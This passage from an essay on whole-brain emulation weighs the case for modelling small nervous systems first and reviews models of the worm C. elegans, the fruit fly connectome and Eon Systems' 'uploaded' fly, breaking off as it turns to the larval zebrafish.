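Nobody could compare Spaun or the Blue Brain model with recordings of a whole brain. Supporters of the staged approach want to begin with a small nervous system, where a comparison of that kind may be possible, and move to larger brains with what they learn. Their argument has four premises:

1. Only in small animals can researchers measure wiring, activity and molecules almost completely, ideally in the same individual.
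2. Only there can they perturb every neuron, and so test a model hard.
3. If a method fails where researchers can measure everything, it will not succeed where they can measure little.
4. What they learn carries over to larger brains. Above all, they hope to learn a structure-to-function mapping, a rule that predicts how neurons behave from their anatomy and molecules.

The claims about measurement and perturbation are mostly sound. The claims about failure and about carrying over need more defence than they usually get.

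### Three programmes

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose to work out the input-output function of every neuron in the worm. This function gives a neuron's output from the recent activity of all the cells that influence it through synapses, gap junctions or neuropeptides. They compare the plan to simulating a microprocessor, which an engineer can do if they know how the transistors are connected and how each one responds. They would count the project a success if a group of, say, 1,000 simulated worms, varied as real worms vary, reacted to any stimulation as a group of real worms does. The simulated worms would also have to crawl, feed, defecate and lay eggs.

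Boyden and Kording are co-authors on Haspel's paper, so their article in The Transmitter is not independent support. It puts more weight on molecules than Haspel's paper does. In their proposal, experimenters would stimulate and record from a living worm, then preserve the same worm and swell its tissue in a gel until its synapses and the molecules in them were visible under a light microscope. With data from enough worms, modellers could learn how a neuron's molecules produce its electrical behaviour. They could check the result by deleting an ion channel in the model, deleting the same channel in a worm by gene editing, and comparing the two.

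Zanichelli and colleagues recommend two parallel efforts. The "detail-first" effort would collect data on function, structure and molecules from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, to find out which biological details an emulation needs. Other teams would develop technology for mammals, including cheaper connectomes, ways to infer a neuron's function from its structure, and computers with enough memory and fast enough links between chips. This position is milder than "worm first" because work on mammals does not have to wait.

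### 1. Measuring a nervous system almost whole

The first reason to start with small animals is that light penetrates only a short way into living tissue. For now, this limits whole-brain recording to animals such as the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by a builder of worm simulations.

Mapping structure has no such limit, because the tissue is dead and researchers can take as long as they need to slice, expand and image it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, but regard a mammalian connectome as hard but possible. If they are right, researchers will map the complete wiring of a mouse brain long before they can record its activity in full.

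One objection is that nobody has made near-complete measurements of even the worm's nervous system. The largest recordings cover about half its neurons. In one set of about 60 freely moving worms, the microscope recorded each neuron 1.7 times a second, and Haspel and colleagues want at least 10 times and preferably 100. The worm's tough outer layer keeps out many of the labels that researchers use to find molecules. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. Near-complete measurement therefore seems feasible but has not been shown to be. The reply is that the remaining obstacles are engineering and money. One existing type of microscope could scan ten paralysed worms at once, about 10 times a second.

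Differences between individual worms are a harder problem. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. But every worm neuron has a name, and a genetic technique that colours the neurons lets researchers find the same one in thousands of animals. Haspel and colleagues propose measuring how much each input-output function varies between worms and drawing the parameters of their simulated worms from that range.

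But drawing each parameter separately could give a simulated worm a combination that no healthy worm has, as in the earlier example of the two synapses. The best reason to take all the measurements from the same individual is to learn which values occur together. Haspel and colleagues list this among the questions that nobody can yet answer.

The word "only" in the premise is also too strong. Researchers recorded tens of thousands of neurons in a living mouse before they mapped the cubic millimetre of visual cortex that contains them. However, a piece of cortex receives much of its input from elsewhere, as Blue Brain's researchers found. When a model of such a piece goes wrong, the cause may be in the model itself or in the missing input.

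### 2. Perturbing every neuron

An experimenter who wants to know how each worm neuron affects every other has about 91,000 pairs to test (302 × 301). A larval zebrafish has about 10 billion pairs and a mouse about 5 million billion. Most pairs have no direct connection, but experimenters still have to find out which ones matter.

Haspel and colleagues propose doing this cheaply by breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein, so that a single flash activates a different random set of neurons in each worm. If those chances are independent, about 72 per cent of the worms would have one, two or three such neurons, and 13 per cent would have none. The paper's estimate of about 80 per cent for the first group is a little high. One microscope running continuously could process about 50,000 worms a year.

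They also estimate how much recording the project would need:

T = c² × K × Δt₀

T is the recording time. Δt₀ is the time it takes to work out how a neuron responds to a single input, which the paper estimates at 10 seconds. K is the number of terms needed to describe one neuron, which the paper sets at 10,000. The factor c measures how much the neuron's inputs rise and fall together. It is 1 when the inputs vary independently, and the paper uses 3 as the worst case if experimenters stimulate neurons at random. This gives 3² × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds, or 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. The paper converts this to 250 days, but 900,000 seconds is 250 hours, so the project is much more manageable than the paper suggests.

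K is largely a guess. If each neuron simply added up its 30 or so inputs, K would be 30 and 45 minutes of recording would be enough. If many groups of three inputs interacted, K could be 100,000 and the recording would have to last 2,500 hours.

The value of c matters even more, which is why the plan depends on stimulation. Observation alone cannot separate inputs that always fire together, like neurons A and B in the earlier example. In real recordings, the weakest patterns of activity are often thousands of times smaller than the strongest. If c were 1,000, the same formula would give more than 3,000 years. Random stimulation breaks up the patterns and lowers c.

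The concrete version of the plan uses paralysed worms, whose neurons may respond differently from those of a crawling worm. Haspel and colleagues would test and refine the model on existing recordings of freely moving worms. These recordings would provide a good held-out test if some were kept out of the refinement. The planned recordings last 1,000 seconds, which is too short for processes that take hours, so the plan leaves out learning. There are about 4.5 million groups of three neurons, too many to test, so the model has to predict most combinations from a sample.

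Experimenters can also run hard tests on models of mammalian brains. They can silence a whole class of cells in a mouse, as they did with layer 4, and a model can fail to predict the result. But many versions of a model can predict the same effect of silencing a class and still make different predictions about single cells. In a worm, experimenters could test the single cells too. They would need to, because behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a model is right, as Tuthill's worm-driven fly showed.

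### 3. What a failure in the worm would show

Sceptics of brain emulation often start from the premise that if any organism could be simulated, it should be the worm. Cogburn argues in *The Simulation That Failed* that the failures to simulate it so far therefore suggest a mistake in the whole idea of uploading a mind. Supporters of the staged approach use the same premise to argue for starting with the worm, because they think faults in a method can be found there with the fewest resources.

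How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the method was to succeed if it was sound. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that wiring and known physiology are enough to build a working model of a nervous system. If they are enough, a worm project with good data succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If they are not, the project still appears to succeed 10 per cent of the time, because modellers can fit the wrong model to the data.

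Suppose the project fails. The chance that the claim is true and the project fails is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The chance that the claim is false and the project fails is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Belief in the claim should therefore fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18 per cent.

With poor data, even a sound method would usually fail. If its chance of success drops from 80 per cent to 30, the same calculation gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or 44 per cent, so a failure barely lowers the probability that the method is sound.

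| Worm project | Chance of success if the claim is true | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data | 80% | 18% | 89% |
| Poor data | 30% | 44% | 75% |

Past worm projects look much more like the bottom row. Haspel and colleagues agree with Schons that a lack of data held these projects back. According to the Asterisk essay, the patch-clamp method was still the only way to measure neurons' electrical properties when they stalled. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on preserving and mapping brains, similarly objects to treating a lack of success so far as proof of impossibility. He was answering a worm researcher who had written that science shows a map of connections to be insufficient.

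However, if modellers can always blame poor data, no worm result will ever count against them. They can avoid this by saying beforehand how much data should be enough, which is a neglected use of the recording-time estimate. If Haspel's team collected several times 250 hours of well-perturbed recordings and the model still failed, the top row would apply.

If a model failed despite good data, the cause would also be unclear. The method might be wrong, or the model might need details that nobody measured, such as neuropeptides. These explanations have different consequences for mammals, and only further experiments on the worm could tell them apart.

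The premise also assumes that a small nervous system is easier to model than a large one once the data are in, which may not be true. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, pointed out in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser that the worm's 302 neurons are nearly all different and do sophisticated jobs on their own, so they are more like 302 brain regions than 302 human neurons. The cortex has many cells of each type, so errors in modelling single cells matter less. If a modeller gets the strength of every neuron wrong by about 30 per cent, at random, and 100 similar neurons together drive a movement, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 3 per cent. If one neuron drives the movement, as can happen in a worm, the total is off by the full 30 per cent.

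So a method could fail on the worm and work on a rat. As an illustration, suppose wiring plus known physiology has an 80 per cent chance of being enough for the rat if it is enough for the worm, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is enough for the worm would then put the chance for the rat at 60 per cent. A failure on the worm would lower the rat figure to 47 per cent if the data were good, but only to 57.5 per cent if they were poor. Cogburn's argument needs a much stronger link between the worm and the rat.

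People also cite a computer chip in support of the premise. Eric Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor found in early home computers. As *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts, the methods failed to explain what the chip was doing, even though every part of it could be observed. This is good evidence about methods of interpreting data, and it should worry anyone who uses them on a mouse. But engineers had already simulated the same chip from its transistors, well enough to run games on it. The example therefore supports building models from fully measured parts, as Haspel and colleagues propose.

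### 4. Carrying the lessons over to larger brains

The staged approach, which starts with the worm, could also help researchers model mammalian brains. A human cortical neuron has about 10,000 inputs, and Haspel and colleagues accept that experimenters probably cannot work out its input-output function by stimulating them. They want to predict the function instead from a connectome annotated with molecules, using a rule learned in the worm. They call this a "Rosetta-stone-like translation" between anatomy and function.

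To learn how to estimate the strength of a synapse, for example, experimenters would stimulate one neuron in a small animal, measure the effect on the next, and then preserve the animal and measure the synapse's size and receptors. After doing this for thousands of synapses, they could fit a rule that predicts strength from size and receptors, and test it on animals they had not used to fit it. In a mouse, they would measure only size and receptors and use the rule to estimate strength.

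One objection is that a rule learned from the worm may fail in the mouse. Most worm neurons signal by graded voltage, and the worm's motor neurons are thought to lack the sodium channels that produce spikes in mammals. A rule fitted to such cells would not describe how a neuron's sodium channels set its threshold. Haspel and colleagues acknowledge the difference but expect some principles to carry over. Boyden and Kording cite two earlier findings that held in mammals. Research on the sea slug *Aplysia* showed how certain enzymes regulate the strength of synapses, and research on the crab's stomach circuit showed how circuits keep themselves stable.

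Those were general principles, though, and a structure-to-function mapping has to produce numerical values. Haspel and colleagues also compare their project to sequencing the worm's genome, which biologists did before sequencing the human one. The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because all animals' DNA uses the same four letters, so a machine that sequences a worm's can sequence a person's. Nobody has shown that anatomy translates into function in the same way across species.

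The worm has 302 neurons to a mouse's 70 million, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the receiving side of its synapses still has about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's. If modellers need to know those proteins, each worm neuron could take nearly as much work to model as a mouse neuron, though the worm would still take far less work in total. If detailed models of the worm worked equally well without most of its synaptic proteins, it would be useful to know that before anyone tried to map the proteins in a mouse.

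Some who accept the staged approach would therefore start elsewhere. Koene prefers the fruit fly, which sees, walks on legs and is closer to mammals in what its brain does. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposes insects as the intermediate stage, partly because honeybees can count and remember for months. Collins also hopes that a working virtual insect would persuade funders that emulating larger brains is not too ambitious. The larval zebrafish has the further advantage of being a vertebrate with spiking neurons. A mapping that held in the worm, the fly and the fish would be much more likely to hold in the mouse than one fitted to only one of them, and this is the best argument for the three-animal version that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend.

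Researchers could also learn part of the mapping in the mouse itself. They can already record a mouse neuron in a slice and then examine the same cell's anatomy and genes. This avoids extrapolating from one species to another, but it does not show whether the fitted cell models work together in a whole brain. Evidence from small nervous systems and from mammals is complementary, and supporters of the staged approach tend to understate the value of the mammalian evidence.

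### Does emulation require understanding?

Koene considers the central problem to be system identification, which means working out what a part does from its input and output signals. He criticised the 2008 roadmap for concentrating on mapping structure and leaving this problem aside. A researcher first has to choose which signals matter. In a computer chip, the ones and zeros matter and the researcher can ignore the heat. In a brain, spikes may be enough in some places, while other places may need a closer look at receptors.

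Koene's remedy is to break a piece of tissue into small subsystems, identify each one, and see whether together they reproduce the behaviour of the whole piece. This approach also proceeds in stages, from smaller to larger pieces of tissue but not necessarily from smaller to larger animals. He suggested starting with the retina or a very small animal, but hesitated over the worm because of its oddities. He suspected that a worm model would speed up research less than progress on devices that replace part of a mammal's hippocampus by predicting the spikes it would have produced.

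Steven Byrnes, who studies brain algorithms and AI safety, doubts that anyone can emulate a brain by identifying its parts without also understanding what they are for. One of his examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin in pulses every few minutes while a baby suckles. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour to reproduce, and the cells were unusually easy to study. They still needed decades to build a model of individual neurons that produced the pulses, partly because the cells communicate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which usually receive signals. A modeller who had never heard of the pulses would not have noticed that a model failed to produce them.

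Byrnes also describes how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill. They can learn this when the illness comes a few hours after the meal, and the learning seems to depend on molecular changes that last three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the past few seconds would collect data that made no sense.

He attributes the opposite view to the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist David Dalrymple, though he warns that he may have misunderstood them. On this view, researchers need to know how each kind of neuron turns inputs into outputs and how the neurons connect. They can then run the simulation without knowing why it works, much as someone can copy a program to another computer and run it without reading the code. The copy works because engineers know exactly what each instruction does. The dispute is whether neuroscientists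 can know neurons that precisely without understanding the circuits, or whether they will keep overlooking things like the dendrites that release hormones.

The worm is a good place to test this. Haspel's plan is close to the view that Byrnes attributes to Hanson and Dalrymple, because it involves measuring input-output functions without first working out what each circuit is for. If the resulting model behaved like a worm in situations not used to fit it, Byrnes's case would be much weaker. He counts the lack of a working worm model as evidence for his side, although he says he does not know the details. The calculation above suggests that this is weak evidence so far. His food example does show a gap in the plan, since recordings of 1,000 seconds could not reveal a process that lasts for hours.

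### The cost of waiting

The most practical objection is that years spent on worms delay the mapping of mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large worm project could well take staff from a mouse project.

Some researchers would go straight to larger brains. Dalrymple worked on the worm and wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating it was still an open problem in 2020. He dropped the project in 2012. In a later talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*, he set out a ten-year plan for uploading in which AI estimates the parameters of neurons from images of preserved tissue. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about his plan, one participant names labelling proteins in the cell membrane as the main obstacle. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford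 initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, although some doubt that this is feasible or useful.

Dalrymple's plan needs a structure-to-function mapping as much as the staged approach does, because images of dead tissue don't show neural activity. An AI that estimates parameters has to learn from cases with known answers, and small animals are one of the few sources of many such cases. AI could shorten the worm stage, but it seems unlikely to remove the need for this data.

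Cost is another reason to start small. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Part of the case for the detail-first prong is that funders will want evidence before they spend that much. Cheaper mapping takes years to develop, so there is little reason to delay that work until the worm is finished. But if a mouse connectome arrived before anyone had a reliable way to set the parameters of a model built from it, mouse modellers would have the same problem worm modellers have had since 1986.

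## What models of the worm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish have shown

Worm modellers have had a connectome for forty years. Fly modellers have had one of the whole adult brain for only two years, yet they have already predicted which neurons make a fly start feeding and confirmed some of those predictions in living flies. This is a problem for the view that the worm has to come first. But experimenters have given worm models much harder tests than fly models, so the two sets of results are difficult to compare directly.

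### Early attempts to simulate the worm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of how the worm crawls in 1991. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, found only three attempts to simulate the complete animal. One began at the University of Oregon in about 1997, and another, the Perfect C. elegans Project, began in Japan a year later. According to Asterisk, neither got far.

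The third was Virtual C. elegans, which a team at Hiroshima University described in 2004. Its simulated worm responded to pokes on the head but did little else. The team did not know the electrical properties of the worm's connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke as a real one would. The reaction was therefore part of the calibration and could not validate the model.

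The early modellers knew from the 1986 map which neurons connect, but not whether a given synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Ten connections that could each excite or inhibit allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) different circuits, even if their strengths are known, and the worm has thousands of synapses.

Dalrymple, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point in a comment on the LessWrong post, comparing a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, would use light to perturb single neurons thousands of times and record the effect on the others, while a statistical program chose the next perturbation. He expected to finish in two or three years.

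When another reader asked for numbers, Dalrymple gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8 per cent chance that one would exist by the start of 2020. Others thought the remaining 0.2 per cent was far too little to allow for everything that could go wrong. Dalrymple assigned 0.04 per cent to a disaster that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16 per cent to the worm being too hard to simulate by then. He also admitted that his estimate probably reflected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. He abandoned Nemaload in 2012, and no such simulation existed by either date.

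The forecasts also had no agreed test of when a simulation was "complete". When asked how anyone would judge this, Dalrymple said he would go by whether the result satisfied him. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

OpenWorm began at about the same time as Nemaload and took the opposite approach. Its founders wanted to combine what biologists already knew in one simulation, fill the gaps with estimates and replace the estimates as data arrived. The project still exists, but according to the Asterisk essay, a lack of data has kept it from making much progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in ten years.

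Recent work with OpenWorm's model has mostly improved the software. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran all 302 neurons on a chip designed for spiking networks, 514 to 1,211 times faster than the usual simulator. They checked the chip's output against that simulator rather than a worm, which verifies the simulation but does not validate the model. Their version also treats every neuron as a spiking point neuron, although few worm neurons seem to spike. OpenWorm's design document, *DD002*, still lists one of the scripts for checking the simulated worm's path as "to be created".

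### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

Twelve years after Dalrymple's comment, a group at Princeton University carried out an experiment much like the one he had wanted, described in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The group bred worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and coloured markers that identified each cell. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded the activity of the others.

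Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of them, or about 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. They call these pairs functionally connected, whatever route the signal takes. Their standard for counting a connection was strict, so the true number is probably higher. About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory.

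They then built a model from the anatomy to see whether it would predict these responses. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and data on gene expression set its sign. The model had some success, since the pairs it predicted would respond strongly did respond more than the rest. But it predicted the sizes of the responses badly. Randi and colleagues scored it with a measure called R²:

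R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

The anatomical model's R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. A perfect model has an R² of 1. For example, if guessing the average gives a total squared error of 100 and the model gives 120, R² is −0.2.

Wrong connection strengths and signs could explain this, so Randi and colleagues fitted them to the measurements without adding any connection missing from the connectome. The fit improved but stayed poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

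To check, they repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside their synapses. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the anatomy. The neuron RID was the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, so the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through chemicals released outside synapses, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second.

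Randi and colleagues also used the measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were more accurate than those of the anatomical model, which were in turn more accurate than predictions from raw synapse counts.

With their added genes, the worms in the experiment crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by chemicals that drift between cells may suit an animal as small as the worm, and that the size of a mammal's brain might limit how fast and how far such signals spread. If so, this kind of signalling may matter less in a mouse than in the worm.

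### Does the wiring predict the worm's activity after all?

Part of the same group soon reached a more hopeful conclusion. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a model to some of the stimulation recordings. In outline, the model is:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x(t) lists the activity of every neuron at one moment, and u(t) is the experimenter's stimulus. The matrix A contains the strength of the connection between each pair of neurons. The researchers set an entry to zero if the connectome has no synapse between the two neurons, and fitted the rest.

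A signal can reach neurons that have no synapse from the stimulated cell. Suppose neuron 1 drives neuron 2, and neuron 2 drives neuron 3, each with a strength of 0.5. A stimulus of 1 to neuron 1 then produces an activity of 0.25 in neuron 3 two steps later.

Creamer and colleagues then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those of worms whose data they had not used to fit it. The model matched the worms' responses 92 per cent as well as the responses of different groups of worms matched each other. For example, if the average responses of two groups had a correlation of 0.6, the model's correlation with the worms would be about 0.55. Models with the same number of connections but shuffled wiring did much worse. The model also predicted the activity of neurons left out of the data, using the activity of the others.

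The same laboratory had thus reported that anatomy predicts responses badly and that a model confined to the anatomy predicts them well. Differences in how the models were built and scored help to explain this. Randi's first model took its connection strengths from synapse counts, while Creamer's learned them from recordings of stimulated worms. Randi's team also fitted the strengths, but with simplifying assumptions. All variation between trials lowers R², including variation that no model could predict, whereas the 92 per cent is relative to how well the responses repeat.

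So the worm's wiring seems to be a very useful constraint on a model, but researchers cannot simply read the strengths off it. Two other comparisons also found mismatches between the wiring and measured activity. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Leifer's group divided the worm's neurons into clusters by wiring and again by measured responses, and the clusters did not overlap except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), researchers simulated the wiring and looked for groups of neurons that synchronise. Their groups differed from those in Randi's measurements, although the two studies did not cover the same set of neurons.

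The importance of signalling outside the synapses is less clear. Adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve Creamer's predictions, so such signals may account for only a small share of all signalling. Creamer told The Transmitter that they could still be very important for individual pairs of neurons, and that differences between worms may hide some of them. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved, thinks the work could be a significant advance but points out that the causes remain hidden inside the model. He suggests testing it on a part of the worm that biologists already understand well, such as its sensory system.

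Creamer's model is also linear, so it predicts that stimulating two neurons at once produces the sum of their separate effects. A real worm's neurons might not behave this way. Randi and colleagues want future experiments to stimulate several neurons together, which would be a hard test of the model.

Randi's team made at most about 75 hours of recordings (113 worms for 40 minutes each). Haspel and colleagues estimate that 45 minutes would be enough if neurons simply added up their inputs, but their main estimate is 250 hours. Existing data may therefore be plentiful for a linear model but too scarce for the full input-output functions that Haspel's group wants.

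### Forecasting the worm's activity and making it crawl

In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) tested how far adding data, without using the connectome, would improve predictions of the worm's neural activity. They combined eight sets of recordings from 284 worms, trained artificial neural networks on the first half of each recording, and tested them on the second half. The networks had to predict each neuron's activity about two-thirds of a second ahead.

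The networks' error fell steadily as the researchers added data, and at similar rates across the eight sources. This supports the call by Boyden, a co-author, for more recordings. But only networks with feedback loops beat a very simple baseline, which predicts that nothing will change in the next two-thirds of a second. Simeon and colleagues say that their models cannot yet forecast the worm's activity over longer periods. They also tested the models on the same worms they had trained them on, so their test was easier than Creamer's.

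Other models of the worm include a simulated body. Shlizerman and Kim, in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), described a model of 279 connected neurons that drives muscles and receives feedback when outside forces push on the body. It produced typical worm movements when they injected current into chosen neurons. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese group published in 2024, models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in more detail, and its simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) describes it as a detailed model of a circuit for sensing and movement, in a closed loop with a simulated body and environment. BAAIWorm does not model the whole nervous system, and its lifelike movement is weak evidence that its neurons behave like real ones.

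*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) describes in more detail the neurons that command the worm's movements. It covers a core group of them, which receives input from more than a hundred other neurons. The researchers took the wiring from the connectome and worked out the neurons' properties from recordings. The model switches between forward and backward crawling at seemingly random moments, as worms do. In a later version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the researchers stimulated the core neurons one at a time in the simulation to produce a map that can be compared with Randi's. This comparison is a better test than the match with normal activity, because recordings of the worm's brain had helped to set the parameters.

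The most recent success uses a model that leaves out the circuit. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicted a worm's movements from a neural recording withheld from training. To make the problem manageable, it assumed that each neuron's activity is independent of the others' given the worm's behaviour. This assumption works well enough for translating between activity and movement, but the model has no connections between neurons, so it cannot predict the effect of cutting one.

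### A fly brain with one fitted constant

People spent about 33 person-years correcting the first version of the female fly's connectome, known as FlyWire, according to Mineault.

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a model in about the simplest way possible. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave all of them the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is:

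strength = sign × number of synapses × w

The sign depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which software predicted from the electron microscope images. The constant w is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu and colleagues found a suitable value by trial and error. They therefore fitted one number for more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues fitted 734 numbers for their smaller model of the fly's motion-detecting circuit.

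Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and grooming, which biologists had already studied closely. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and, later, its water-sensing neurons. The neurons that became active in response matched those that respond to tastes in living flies and that a fly needs to start feeding. They then activated other neurons in the feeding region, one type at a time, and the model predicted which would make a motor neuron fire. They checked these predictions by switching on the same neurons with light in living flies and watching what the flies did.

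The model also predicted how tastes combine, including how a bitter taste suppresses feeding. When the researchers activated the model's touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae, the signal spread to a small group of neurons that make the fly groom its antennae, as it does in the animal.

These results are impressive because they come from perturbation tests and the team did not use the behaviour to fit thousands of parameters. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that has since built on the model, said in a launch announcement that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy (the text appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*). Michael Andregg of the same company put the figure at 91 per cent. Either figure would apply only to the behaviours that researchers checked, which are a small part of what a fly does.

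A connectome model with one constant does less well elsewhere. The Transmitter reports that some cells in the fly's visual system do not respond as the connectome predicts. The Asterisk essay argues that Shiu's model isn't a simulation of a fly, because it can predict the behaviour of particular groups of neurons but not of the whole brain. The model cannot learn, for example, since its connections never change. Shiu has been open about these simplifications. Many biologists would be glad to have a tool for choosing which neurons to test next, whether or not it counts as a simulation.

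### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (8 March 2026), Andregg announced that Eon Systems had connected the fly's brain to a simulated body and called the result "a real uploaded animal". A video showed the fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. Andregg acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the team could not trace its real motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the body the brain came from.

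Two days later the company explained how it had made the video, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was mainly Shiu's model, and Shiu is now the company's head of engineering. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed information between the two:

- When the fly's legs or mouthparts touched virtual food, the program activated the matching taste neurons. Virtual dust activated touch neurons on the antennae.
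- The brain model calculated how activity spread from there.
- The program read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, such as two that help a fly turn and one that makes it walk forward.
- Separate controllers converted these commands into movements of the body.

The controllers had been trained to imitate walking flies. Eon's team chose by hand how much a given neuron's firing should change, for example, the fly's turning speed. The team compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the controllers, rather than the brain model, coordinated the six legs, so the lifelike walking in the video is no evidence that the brain model is right.

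The rest of the video adds less than it seems to. Shiu's model had already predicted feeding and grooming without a body. The team also fed activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues into the simulated brain, but describes this input as somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain, and the program read only a handful. The company itself says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

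Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Without more details, he said, nobody could tell whether Eon's brain was more accurate than a random one. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory proposed a control: replace the connectome with a randomly connected network and see whether the same behaviours appear. Shiu partly agreed with the critics and said he would prefer to call the fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

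Bingni Brunton, who led the work on the worm-driven fly with Tuthill, rushed to publish it in response to the announcement. All the learning in that experiment took place outside the worm's connectome, so the team concluded that a randomly connected network could have replaced the connectome.

Eon's fly deserves somewhat more credit than the worm-driven one, because biologists have linked its steering neurons to steering in real flies, and its taste neurons are taste neurons in real flies too. If Eon shuffled the brain's wiring but kept the same controllers, and the fly then neither found food nor stopped to groom, that would be evidence that the wiring helps produce this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company has instead announced a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. No mouse connectome exists, and nobody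 has a tested rule for setting the strengths of its synapses.

Better data on the fly should make some of the hand-made links unnecessary. The male connectome that started the September 2026 craze for virtual flies has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Another map, published in June 2026 and described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) uses untrained wiring, which is a good way to answer the objection that training, not biology, produced the behaviour. Mineault still considers a full loop from the senses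 to movement in an intact connectome an open research problem.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain

Of the three animals, the larval zebrafish has the best recordings of a whole brain but the least developed circuit models. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* describes recordings of about 69,000 to 102,000 neurons in each of three immobilised fish. This is close to the whole brain, which the microscope scanned about twice a second.

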